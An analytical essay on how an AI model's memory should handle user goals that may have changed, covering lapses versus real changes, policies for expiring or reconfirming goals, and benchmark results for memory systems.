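| Ask the user | Only the user can settle it | "Make it like last time", when several things fit |

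Checking a source can seldom replace asking the user about a stale goal. An assistant could look up whether the October marathon took place, but not whether the user still wants to run one.

The main test had 70 items, and asking was the right choice for 12 of them. Two people who labelled the items independently agreed on 94%. Given only short definitions of the actions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each chose to ask on 6 of the 12, Gemma4-E4B on 5 and Qwen3.5-9B on none. Adding a short list of rules raised Haiku to 9 and Sonnet to 8, but Gemma fell to 3 and Qwen reached only 1. With so few items, small differences could easily be due to chance.

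In another version, the models had to call a tool instead of naming an action, and their choices often changed. The number of times each model chose to ask can be calculated from the published precision and recall figures.

| Model | Named "ask" | Called the tool for asking | Same action both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 24 | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 20 | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 | 8 | 23% |
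| Gemma4-E4B | 8 | 0 | 24% |

Claude Haiku asked the user 24 questions, twice as many as the items required, and 17 of them were unnecessary. That many questions would have worn out her patience. Gemma never asked and saved to memory 41 times, although only 18 items should have been stored, so it would have filled her record with things she never meant to last.

Li, Yao and Zheng warn against concluding that models say one thing and do another, because the two versions also differed in their wording and in the role they gave the model. Showing that the tools caused the change would require repeating the test with matching prompts. Whatever the cause, if such differences can alter nearly half of a model's choices, a designer needs to test the exact prompt and tools that the product will use.

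The benchmark also provides little evidence about old goals in particular. The full labelling rules call for asking about an expired preference when a mistake would matter, but the rules given to the models left this out. The researchers have written a complete set but haven't yet tested it. They also assume that a wrong entry in memory is worse than an unnecessary question, without measuring how bad either is.

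Training may help an assistant choose better questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes a method that rewards a model for questions that reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and make its later actions more reliable. Both conditions matter. Uncertainty about a goal is highest when *p* is 0.5, but if none of the user's requests depend on that goal, asking about it only interrupts her.

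Until models choose more consistently when to ask about a stored goal, it seems safer to leave that decision to the assistant's software. The model can judge whether the goal would affect the answer, since that requires understanding the request. The software can then compare *p* with the range for that kind of goal, check how recently the assistant last asked, and prompt the model to ask or carry on.

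## Telling a changed goal from a lapse

When the user asks for a fine-dining restaurant in December, she may have given up saving for a deposit. She may be making an exception she would defend the next morning. Or the request may be a lapse, meaning an act or request that goes against a goal she still holds. The message can look the same in all three cases, but entry (B) is out of date only if she has given up saving.

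Methods that favour recent evidence handle lapses badly. People seldom need to resolve to do something they will want to do anyway. If she was trying to eat out less, she probably likes restaurants and expected to keep wanting to go to them. An assistant that drops (B) the next time she asks for one abandons the goal in the situation she set it for. The earlier estimate of 0.31 for (B) after the request assumed that 20% of people who are still saving would ask for such a restaurant in a given month. If temptation raises that to 40%, the estimate is 0.47, not much below the 0.53 before she asked.

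### Resolutions and ordinary intentions

The philosopher Richard Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, calls an intention a resolution if it is meant partly to defeat contrary desires that the person expects to have. Someone who plans to eat at one restaurant and then prefers another is at most fickle, but someone who abandons a resolution because of the very desire it was meant to defeat may be weak-willed. In a similar example from Bruxvoort, a person who intends to have fried rice for lunch because she likes it can switch to quesadillas without a thought. If she has resolved to have it, she also thinks that she shouldn't change her mind without some special reason.

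Most stored preferences are like the plain intention, so a contrary request is good evidence that they have changed. But (D), the wish for blunt criticism, may be partly a resolution. A novelist who asks for bluntness in January may know that she will want praise after a bad day in March.

Holton thinks it is sometimes reasonable to drop a resolution. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one would be stubborn to carry on. On his account, only an unreasonable revision counts as weakness of will. So even if the assistant knew that (B) was a resolution, it would still need to know whether she had a good reason to drop it.

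A person's preference can also reverse for an evening without any change in what she values. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, explains this by the way people discount the future, with the steepest discount on what is nearest. As a simple version, suppose that something worth *A* when it arrives is worth this much to her *D* months beforehand:

V = A / (1 + D)

Suppose a dinner is worth 4 on the night, and the money saved by skipping it is worth 10 three months later.

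| When she considers it | Value of the dinner | Value of the saving | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months before | 1.33 | 1.67 | Saving |
| One month before | 2.00 | 2.00 | Neither |
| That evening | 4.00 | 2.50 | The dinner |

The 4 and the 10 stay the same throughout. How much she wants to spend on restaurants next spring is therefore better evidence of whether she is still saving than what she asks for that evening. If she discounted by the same percentage every month, her preference would never reverse, and the time of the request wouldn't matter.

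### The case for the present self

One view is that the user's current desires should decide which goals the assistant serves. Parfit's discussion of past desires strongly supports this view. Between the ages of 7 and 24, he most wanted to be a poet, even if he later came to prefer another career. As an adult he had no desire to write poems, and he thought most people would find it hard to believe that his old desire gave him a strong reason to write them. *Past Desires and the Dead*, by Luper, questions Parfit's case for ignoring desires we no longer care about. Still, an assistant would be little use to a user if it kept serving every goal she no longer had. If she no longer cares about owning a house, the months she spent saving for one are a poor reason to keep recommending cheap meals.

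But this argument is about desires a person has lost, and during a lapse she still has the goal. Parfit also allows for changes of mind that we regard as a corruption, and for clouded judgement. If a friend has promised never to give you cigarettes, your begging for one may not release him, because addiction clouds your judgement.

Parfit says most of us believe that, when nothing clouds your judgement, you can release someone from a promise he made to you, whatever the promise said. He compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order. If the general then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. It seems that an assistant should likewise help a user who once said "Ignore me if I ask for restaurants" and now asks for some, because wanting a good dinner doesn't normally cloud a person's judgement enough to take away her right to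 decide how to spend her evening.

### The case for earlier commitments

The opposite view is that what a person decided after reflection should take priority. Its usual example is Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The opening chapter of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), by the social theorist Jon Elster, explains that people bind themselves to guard against passion, changes of preference and inconsistency over time. They remove options, attach penalties to them, delay them, or keep themselves from knowing about them. An assistant that leaves restaurants out of its answers also keeps the user from knowing about options, but she hasn't chosen this herself.

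In *Ulysses Unbound*, a magazine essay with the same title as Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They have good reason to trust the earlier one, because he gave the order beforehand and knew what would make him plead, and the danger ends once the ship has passed. An assistant whose user wants something different in December has only a remark from January to compare it with, and doesn't know what caused the change or when it should wear off.

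There is also less reason to side with a user's earlier self when the later one has thought the change over. Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, then makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. In middle age he does ask. She may feel bound to the young man she married, as if he were a different person. Her loyalty is understandable in a marriage, but an assistant doesn't owe the same loyalty to the user as they were last January.

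Some psychiatric patients make binding arrangements of this kind, called self-binding directives or Ulysses contracts, in which they agree in advance to involuntary admission and treatment in a future crisis. The patient and a representative of the treatment team sign the directive, and according to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances it covers. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008 (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*).

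Even with self-binding directives, the main worry is overruling someone who can decide for herself. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* asks how clinicians can be sure that a patient's capacity to decide is impaired when they apply the directive. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that the patient is most likely still legally competent at that point. A user who wants a restaurant is plainly competent, and a lapse costs her only a dinner. She also never signed a directive, since the assistant saved (B) from a passing remark. The useful part of the model is that the patient states in advance when her earlier wish should count.

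### The dispute about dementia

Philosophers have debated the authority of earlier wishes most directly in cases of dementia. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, observed that considering a person with dementia as she is now and considering her whole life can give conflicting answers about her interests. He later held that when she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, her earlier view should guide her carers. An advance directive refusing life-extending treatment would then apply even if she now seemed happy. Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replied that carers should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy their lives and take part in them.

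Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, asks instead whether the person can still understand the value she has lost. In one example, a woman with dementia happily gives away heirlooms she once wanted to keep in the family. If she can no longer understand why that mattered to her, he argues, she never revised the old value, so it still counts alongside her present pleasure in giving. A person without such an impairment has revised her values even if she only drifted from them, because it makes sense to ask her why.

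Dworkin's reason for relying on the earlier view therefore doesn't apply to our user, who can understand why she wanted a deposit. Dresser's emphasis on what a patient can enjoy now doesn't settle the matter either, since a healthy person can enjoy a dinner and still care about next year's house. Franklin-Hall's account gives the right answer if she has dropped the goal, but it concerns stable changes. He sets aside temporary shifts of judgement caused by weakness of will, which are the hard cases for (B).

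### What she would endorse on reflection

A third view is that the user's goal is whatever she would endorse now if she thought about it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone learning a subject who keeps asking for direct answers. It leaves open how a system should treat habits that users might not endorse. Franklin-Hall gives a reason to favour reflection. The strength of an urge doesn't determine how much it matters to a person, because she may disown it when she considers it calmly.

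This view seems to fit everyday goals best, because it separates the three readings of the restaurant request. On reflection, she would defend an exception, regret a lapse, and say that a dropped goal no longer matters to her. But the assistant can't observe reflection that hasn't happened, and could easily rely on its own idea of sensible spending instead. She might also decide, on reflection, that she has been too strict with herself. On this view, the January remark is evidence of what she would endorse, but that evidence weakens as the remark ages.

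It also helps to decide how to answer a request separately from whether to update the record of the user's goals. If a user who is saving money wants to eat out tonight, the assistant can help her find a restaurant without concluding that she has stopped saving.

### Signs of a real change

If she repeatedly asks for restaurants when she is calm, she has probably dropped the goal. A request on Monday for a table in three weeks is better evidence of this than one at seven on Friday evening. But people can repeatedly act against a goal they still have. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) studied software that helps people change their habits online, and found that users made their regimens easier over time but expected to make them stricter again very soon. Their choices alone would suggest that they had lost interest. Holton describes a man who repeatedly vows to give up meat and repeatedly gives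 in to steak. If (C) were his entry, the number of times he ate steak wouldn't show whether he still wanted to stop.

In the first few days, a temporary or recurring change in behavior can look like a lasting one. Among the simulated users Vijayvargiya and Lokesh created, 36 try a new habit for five days and then drop it, 51 change their routine for a two-week trip, and 33 vary their behavior by day of the week. These numbers come from the design of the data, so they don't measure how common each pattern is in real life.

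A stated reason is often clearer than a pattern. "We've got the keys, where should we celebrate?" makes it clear that the user's goal has changed. A reason can also show that her situation has changed rather than her taste. In *DRACULA* (2026), people who used AI research agents chose what the agent should do, then chose again five months later. One had first wanted a report to open with definitions because they suited the audience, but later saw no need for them when reading it alone. An assistant that deleted the preference would wrongly leave definitions out of the next report for an audience. Lu and colleagues make a similar point about gifts, which reveal little about the buyer's own taste.

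But people in the middle of a lapse also give reasons. "We'll never afford a place anyway" could be a sober conclusion from a talk with the bank or an excuse for Friday's lapse. Holton says that someone who comes to think a resolution rested on a false premise can drop it without weakness of will, unless the new belief came from the desire the resolution was meant to resist. If the user says the same thing when planning her budget, the assistant has more reason to believe it.

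A related life event makes it more likely that the goal has really changed. If she has just started a better-paid job, she may be saving in another way. But an upsetting event can also cause lapses. Holton cites research in which bad moods made dieters want to eat more, while people who weren't dieting tended to want less, though he warns that the psychology he relies on is unsettled. A user who orders dinner every night in the week after a redundancy may need the deposit plan more than before. Goals can also change without a life event. HorizonBench can't measure how well a system notices such changes, because Li and colleagues tied every change in it to a recorded life event.

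A user's regret comes too late to help with the restaurant request, but it can stop the assistant from wrongly dropping the goal afterwards. "I really shouldn't have, we're meant to be saving" suggests a lapse. "£90 for cold fish" is a complaint about the restaurant and isn't evidence for or against (B). Silence is weak evidence either way, because few people report back to their assistant after dinner.

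The clearest sign that a request may be a lapse is that the user set the goal as a constraint on herself, as in "Don't let me talk you into restaurants". If she gave that instruction in January, it shows what kind of goal she had then, but not whether she still has it in December. She may also have set the goal without much reflection, in a burst of New Year enthusiasm that she wouldn't endorse now.

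### Three ways to respond

Suppose she writes, "Find me somewhere really good for dinner on Friday," and gives no reason.

| Response | What the assistant writes | Where it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Three restaurants | An obvious exception, or a goal she never asked for help with | She gets no help if she wanted it |
| Comply and mention the goal once | Three restaurants, then "You asked me to mention the deposit" | A goal she set as a constraint | It sounds like a telling-off, especially if she has already bought the house |
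| Ask whether the goal has changed | "Are you still eating out less to save for a deposit?" | Repeated requests on calm occasions, or a linked life event | She answers from the mood she is in |

Asking on the spot is also risky if Holton is right that willpower works mainly by keeping a person from reconsidering a resolution. Once she reconsiders, her earlier decision is only one consideration among many. Asking "Are you still saving?" prompts her to reconsider when she is most likely to drop the goal. If she set the goal as a constraint, the assistant should therefore give her the restaurants and ask on another day, such as when she wants help with the 2027 budget. A plain reminder is less risky because it doesn't ask her to decide again.

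"Once" should mean once per outing. If she reads the reminder and still wants a table, the assistant should help her choose one without mentioning the deposit again.

### Marking a goal as self-binding

A record can have a field showing that the user wants help keeping to a goal. Only she should be able to turn it on. "We're trying to eat out less" suggests effort, but she isn't asking anyone to hold her to it, so (B), as saved, is an ordinary goal. Suppose she had added, "If I ask for restaurants on a weeknight, remind me about the deposit." The entry could then include these fields.

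| Field | Entry (B) |
|---|---|
| Self-binding | Yes, at her request on 12 January 2026 |
| Applies to | Weeknight restaurant requests |
| Help she asked for | A reminder about the deposit |
| Evidence against the goal | Fine-dining request on Thursday 10 December 2026, no reason given |
| Way out | She can pause or end it in one sentence |

The evidence field lets the assistant record a lapse without giving it too much weight. Jiang and colleagues conclude from their tests that memory records should include counter-evidence and stop conditions as well as topics. For an ordinary preference, they want the memory to give an older signal less weight when later behaviour stops supporting it. For a self-binding goal, the assistant can save each contrary request without much lowering its confidence that the user still holds the goal, then look at all the requests together when the goal comes up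 for review. Six requests made weeks in advance would justify asking the user whether the goal has changed, but six made on Friday evenings might not.

*SwitchTube* (2026) describes "commitment interfaces", self-control software that holds users to a limit they set earlier on an app or feature. It calls finding the right level of strictness a universal challenge in their design. An assistant that refused to name restaurants would achieve little, since the user could find one in a minute on her phone.

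There is also evidence that stricter commitments can hurt the people who choose them. *Appointments* (2021) offered men a financial commitment to get tested for HIV, and 51% wanted it. Of the men who signed up, 59% didn't go to a clinic and lost their money. For men who wanted the commitment, a simple appointment was nearly twice as effective as the financial commitment, and adding the financial commitment to an appointment made little difference. The figures don't carry over directly to saving, which takes months rather than a single visit, but they show that people who ask for a binding commitment can misjudge whether they will keep it.

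A user who sets a self-binding goal is predicting what she will want later, which people do poorly. She may lose her job, buy the house or find that the plan is making her miserable, and the assistant may not know. She therefore needs to be able to drop the goal without having to convince the assistant.

Making a goal easy to drop does weaken its protection. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects to Holton that an intention not to reconsider is as open to temptation as the intention it protects. Similarly, someone tempted enough to ask for a restaurant can also write "forget the deposit". One remedy is a delay, and Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, include waiting periods among the ways to dampen impulsive actions.

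The assistant should delay only its conclusion about whether the goal has changed. If she writes "forget the deposit" on Friday evening, it should stop the reminders at once and help her with the restaurant. It can put the entry on hold and ask on a later day whether she wants to end the goal. If she asks it to delete the entry, it should do so immediately, without asking.

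## Choosing among the responses and testing the result

An assistant can keep a goal, let it expire, rely on it less or ask about it. Each choice leads to a different kind of mistake, so a designer needs a way to compare them. The penalties assumed for reconfirmation allow a rough comparison.

### Five policies for two goals

In December, 11 months after the user stated goals (B) and (C), the chance that (B), saving by eating out less, still holds is 0.53. The chance for (C), eating no meat, is 0.94. Neither figure takes her restaurant request into account. As before, the penalty is 10 for acting on a stale goal, 4 for ignoring a goal that still holds, and 1 for asking a question. Suppose that each goal affects one of the assistant's answers and that the user answers any question correctly.

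| Policy | Cost for (B) | Cost for (C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep and apply everything | 10 × 0.47 = 4.7 | 10 × 0.06 = 0.6 | 5.3 |
| Drop everything at six months | 4 × 0.53 = 2.1 | 4 × 0.94 = 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Set expiry by kind of goal | 2.1 (dropped) | 0.6 (applied) | 2.7 |
| Ask about both | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Ask only where it pays | 1 (asked) | 0.6 (applied) | 1.6 |

Dropping everything at six months leads to a greater loss than keeping everything, mainly because the assistant forgets a diet that the user almost certainly still follows. Treating the two goals differently halves the loss from keeping everything and requires no questions. Asking about (B) reduces the loss by another 1.1, but also asking about (C) increases it by 0.4.

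Giving (B) less weight would let the assistant hedge, as with the ideas for Friday's dinner. If a mixed answer carried a penalty of 1.5 whether or not she is still saving, this policy's total penalty would be 2.1, slightly more than the total for asking about both.

### When the order changes

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the rows about half-lives, the assistant still uses the original estimates of 12 months for (B) and 120 for (C), because its designer wouldn't know they were wrong.

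| What changes | Keep all | Drop all | Expiry by kind | Ask about both | Ask where it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.3 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| (B) has a half-life of 6 months | 7.8 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| (B) has a half-life of 24 months | 3.3 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| (C) has a half-life of 24 months | 7.4 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| A question costs 0.5 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
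| A question costs 2 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| A question costs 3 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| 25% of users with a stale goal say they still have it | 5.3 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 |

Asking only where it is worthwhile comes first or ties for first in all but two rows. It does worst when the assumed half-life of (C) is wrong, because the assistant never asks about goals it rates as near certain and so never gets the answers that would reveal the error. If the true half-life is below about six years, asking about both goals works better. Since there is no good data on how long people keep such diets, an assistant should occasionally ask a few randomly chosen users about goals it rates as near certain.

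Policies that rely on questions do worse when users answer wrongly. Asking about both does worse than expiry by kind once 14% of users with a stale goal say "yes" anyway. For asking only where it helps, the threshold is the 24% worked out earlier for (B). Some users will also say "no" to a goal they still have. If 10% of answers are wrong in each direction, the loss is 3.1 for asking about both and 2.3 for asking only where it helps.

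When the penalty for asking a question is 3, asking about both becomes the worst policy. The selective policy stops asking and does the same as expiry by kind. This makes expiry by kind a sensible starting point for a designer who doesn't yet know how much questions annoy users.

### Which policy suits which goal

A dated goal such as (A), the marathon, should expire on its date, or earlier if a life event rules it out.

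The assistant should keep following a lasting constraint such as (C) until the user says otherwise. With the penalties of 2 and 10 suggested earlier for this diet, the expected penalty in December is 0.1 for applying the entry and 9.4 for dropping it.

Questions suit life projects, such as buying a house or changing career, where one unnoticed mistake can affect many answers.

For requests about style, such as short answers or the blunt criticism in (D), the assistant can follow the latest request and give older ones less weight. A mistake usually spoils only one answer, and the user can correct it in a sentence. The request in (D) should also stop applying when work on the novel ends.

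Some mistakes are too harmful for the assistant to rely on these averages. Suppose that ignoring a real allergy is 1,000 times as bad as avoiding nuts for a user who has outgrown one. The assistant should then leave nuts out unless the chance that she is still allergic is below about 0.1%. It also shouldn't routinely ask whether she is still allergic, because a careless "no" could be dangerous. The same reasoning can favour dropping a goal quickly. If a running plan could badly damage an injured knee, the assistant should stop suggesting it after one plausible report of an injury, even if the user may still hope to race.

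### Three measures, taken together

A test of such a system should measure how often it uses stale goals, how often it wrongly forgets goals, and how many questions it asks per month. The two goals show what happens if a designer considers only one of these measures. The table gives the expected number of stale uses, wrongly forgotten goals, and questions per user in December.

| Policy | Stale goals applied | Live goals ignored | Questions |
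|---|---|---|---|
| Keep and apply everything | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop everything at six months | 0 | 1.47 | 0 |
| Set expiry by kind of goal | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Ask about both | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ask only where it pays | 0.06 | 0 | 1 |

An assistant that deletes every goal gets a perfect score for removing stale goals and asks no questions, but it also loses the goals the user still has. Asking the user about every goal avoids both mistakes until the user stops reading the questions.

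An answer should count as stale use only if it treats an ended goal as current. Wang and colleagues told their judge model not to count an outdated memory if the answer mentions it only as a contrast or uses it correctly as history. Without this exception, "You were training for a marathon last spring" would count as a mistake.

Wrongful forgetting should include goals that the assistant has kept but ignores. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the text retrieved from memory contained the correct value in 55 test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. A count of deleted entries would have missed the other 25.

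Questions also need sorting into useful and unnecessary ones. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) measures both redundant confirmation and false common ground, or wrongly treating something as agreed. It also reports on what the agents stored: one agent, Hermes, kept outdated values after 27 to 47% of revisions.

The results mean little without a simple baseline, such as no memory. In *TEPA* (2026), after users had completely reversed their preferences, a memory that kept every entry succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 84% for no memory. Searching the raw conversations is another good baseline. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 memory systems with a two-round search of this kind on LongMemEval, a common memory test, and all 11 did worse than the search with each of the three models tried. LongMemEval suits plain search, and some of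 the systems did better than search on other tests, but a designer should check that an elaborate memory is worth having before tuning how it forgets.

### Scoring remembering and forgetting together

Memora, the benchmark in *From Recall to Forgetting*, puts the first two measures into one score. It simulates ten professionals over a week, a month and a quarter. The simulator records everything that is valid before and after each session, including preferences, activities and goals, and language models then write the conversations. Each question comes with a list of things the answer must include and a list of outdated things it must leave out. The score for a question is

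score = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA))

where MPA is the share of required items that the answer includes and FAA is the share of outdated items that it leaves out. The weight λ is the number of outdated items divided by the number of items on both lists.

Suppose the user asks in December how to stay active. A good answer must account for her injured knee, her liking for swimming and her two free evenings, and leave out the marathon. An answer that covers all three but adds a long training run scores 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. One that covers only the knee and suggests nothing harmful scores 0.33. The score counts items without weighting mistakes by the harm they do, so the more dangerous answer can score higher.

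The table averages the published scores, out of 100, for six memory systems and for four language models. The language models ran without extra reasoning and read as much of the history as they could hold.

| Task | Memory systems: week / month / quarter | Language models: week / month / quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering | 57 / 33 / 29 | 25 / 20 / 20 |
| Recommending | 53 / 45 / 40 | 48 / 47 / 50 |
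| Reasoning, such as judging progress on a goal | 18 / 5 / 5 | 6 / 2 / 4 |

The memory systems performed worse as the history grew, partly because they used more outdated information. The penalty for this averaged 18 points out of 300 over a week and 30 over a quarter. The researchers also examined 25 wrong recommendations by the best memory system for that task, and 16 of them occurred because the system failed to forget an old preference. Comparing the two columns is less informative, because all the memory systems used GPT-4o-mini to answer, an older model than most of those in the second column.

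*From Recall to Forgetting* argues that real use would be harder, because people often change without saying so. But Memora also includes far more change than most people's lives do. Over the quarter, each persona has about 22 sessions and five updates or deletions a day. A system that fails on Memora might cope with a user who drops two goals a year, provided it notices when she does.

### What stricter filtering costs

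PersistBench shows the trade-off between the two kinds of mistake especially clearly. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 200 cases in which a memory from another part of the user's life should stay out of the answer, and the median failure rate on these was the 53% mentioned earlier. The median was 98% on another 200 cases, in which a stored belief shouldn't sway a factual answer, and 16.5% on 100 cases in which the model needs a memory.

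In the first two groups, a case counts as failed if any of its three answers fails. If the three answers failed independently, a 53% failure rate for cases would mean that about 22% of single answers fail. Failures probably cluster in the hardest cases, so the real rate for single answers should be between 22% and 53%.

Pulipaka and colleagues then tried showing the model only memories that closely matched the question. As they raised the required similarity from 0 to 60%, the average failure rate for irrelevant memories fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. When a language model chose the memories instead, the failure rate for irrelevant memories fell only from 50% to 31%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose only from 19% to 27%. The benchmark's memories are all supposed to be true, so it measures the harm from applying a memory in the wrong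 place. A system could do well on it and still use stale goals.

Search can also miss a lasting preference while finding outdated ones. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on 819 delivery, shopping and travel tasks for 56 invented users, whose preferences change an average of 48 times each. It compared two kinds of memory. In one, a model keeps rewriting a summary of the user's preferences. In the other, the system searches pieces of the original history for text similar to the request.

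They describe one user in detail, a woman who switched from spicy food to light Cantonese food in March 2027 and later stopped eating pork. For a task in June, the search returned her old orders of spicy hotpot, while the summary recorded the switch. In September she asked for a Cantonese sweet soup. Both systems included her newer love of durian, but the search missed her long-standing rule of ordering only from places rated 4.3 or higher. The assistant using the search didn't check the rating and ordered from a shop rated 4.0.

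The failed order was therefore a case of wrongful forgetting, although the search had also returned stale material. Over this user's 20 tasks, the average reward was 0.18 higher with the summary than with the search. The case probably exaggerates the difference, since the gap across all users was usually much smaller. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.45 with the summary, 0.43 with the search and 0.50 with the full history.

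Better memory would solve only part of the problem. When Chen and colleagues gave the models the user's correct preferences, the Claude models still averaged only 51 out of 100. The Claude models averaged 27 on tasks that required the assistant to notice missing information and ask for it or look it up, compared with 46 on ordinary personalized tasks.

### Errors before the model answers

An assistant can answer correctly even when its memory is faulty. If the memory system gives the model both an old goal and its replacement, the model may happen to choose the right one. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* therefore examines the text that the memory system gives the model. Its main test has 1,200 requests about facts such as meeting times, and most of these facts have changed at least once.

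The system files each fact under a key, such as "standup with Alex", and a new value replaces the old one under that key. No request retrieved an old value when the keys were correct, but 70.3% did when the system ignored them. In a follow-up with 240 requests, the memory without keys returned an outdated value 154 times. One small model repeated the outdated value in 45 answers and another in 67, so checking only for outdated answers would have missed more than half of these faults.

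Choosing the right key was the hard part, and the two possible errors match the two mistakes an assistant can make with goals. If the system files a new version of an entry under a new key, the old version stays active. When the system missed 20% of these matches, 37% of requests returned an old value. If the system files something under another entry's key, it can silently replace an unrelated entry that still holds. When this error occurred at a rate of 20%, 22.5% of requests had lost their current value. For our user, the first error would leave "get fit" active beside "swim two kilometres twice a week", and the second might replace "eats no meat" with "wants high-protein dinners".

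Language models recognized more of the revisions than a simple rule did, but they sometimes chose the wrong key. The rule produced the current value and no wrong ones for 78% of requests, compared with 56% to 64% for the four models. On 32 questions from LongMemEval, where the system had to invent the keys, no method matched the old and new versions in more than about 6% of cases. Goals rarely come with a ready-made key either, so any system that relies on replacing old entries may have the same problem.

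A designer should therefore log which goals the model received, which ones the system withheld, and why. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends making retention and deletion auditable and, where possible, reversible. Without such a log, a tester who sees a running plan in December can't tell whether the system failed to retire the marathon goal or the model ignored the label.

### What the tests leave out

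Most of these tests, including *STALE* and HorizonBench, use simulated users. This gives researchers an exact record of what was true and when, which real users can't provide. *From Recall to Forgetting* also mentions the cost and privacy problems of collecting and labelling months of real conversations. But the simulation's designers set the rate of change, the hints users give and the share of goals that survive an event, so an assistant's designer can't use the results to choose a half-life for (B).

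Two studies are partial exceptions. *MemUse* (2026) had 40 people write to an AI diary companion between November 2025 and February 2026, and randomly assigned one of seven memory settings to each of 1,872 sessions. Its design is a good model for a field test, but it compared ways of supplying past conversations, and four months is short for most stored goals. *MobileMem* (2026) describes its benchmark as covering a year of real user activities. But none of these tests follows real people's goals for several years and checks which ones they still have.

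### A field test

A company could compare the main policies by randomly assigning consenting users to one of four groups for at least a year:

- **No expiry:** the assistant keeps and applies every goal.
- **Expiry:** each goal has a date, event or lifetime suited to its kind, and the assistant stops applying it at that point.
- **Weighting:** the assistant lowers its confidence in each goal with time and evidence, and hedges its answers when it is unsure.
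- **Reconfirmation:** the assistant asks when an answer depends on a doubtful goal and the question is worth its cost.

All four groups should handle allergies and injuries in the same cautious way. The company should assign each user, rather than each session, to a group, because a question answered in one session changes the record for every later one.

To find out which goals still hold, researchers could interview users every three months about a random sample of their entries. They should ask users what they want now before showing them the old entries, and should not share the answers with the assistant. Repeating some interviews after two weeks would show how much answers vary by chance. The interviews might also prompt users to update their entries, so the researchers should interview some users in each group only at the end.

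The assistant also needs a way to detect goals it was wrong to drop. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) points out that a memory the system never retrieves produces no evidence of its value, since nobody sees the answer it would have led to. For a small random share of requests, the assistant could write one answer with a goal it has marked as expired and one without it, and let the user choose without knowing which is which. Her choice would be weak evidence of whether she still has the goal, but it would show whether dropping the entry made the answer worse.

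Satisfaction ratings shouldn't be the main result. Nine of the 40 people in *MemUse* gave nearly the same rating every time, and a user can be satisfied with an answer that leaves out restaurants she would have liked. The researchers should report the three measures separately and set limits in advance, such as no more than two questions a month and no meaningful rise in wrongful forgetting. They should also count people who turn the memory off or leave, since the most annoyed users may be the first to do so.

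The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose one policy cuts the share of relevant answers that use a stale goal from 20% to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 900 independent answers per group. But answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. With ten answers per user and a correlation of 0.2 between them, each group would need about 2,500 answers, or 250 users. If a quarter of the users drop out, the company would have to recruit more than 1,300 people in all.

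Even then, a one-year test would provide much more evidence about (B) than about (C). If savings goals have a half-life of 12 months, about 125 of 250 users would give theirs up during the test. With a half-life of 120 months, only about 17 of 250 vegetarians would start eating meat again, which is too few to compare how well the policies handle lasting constraints.
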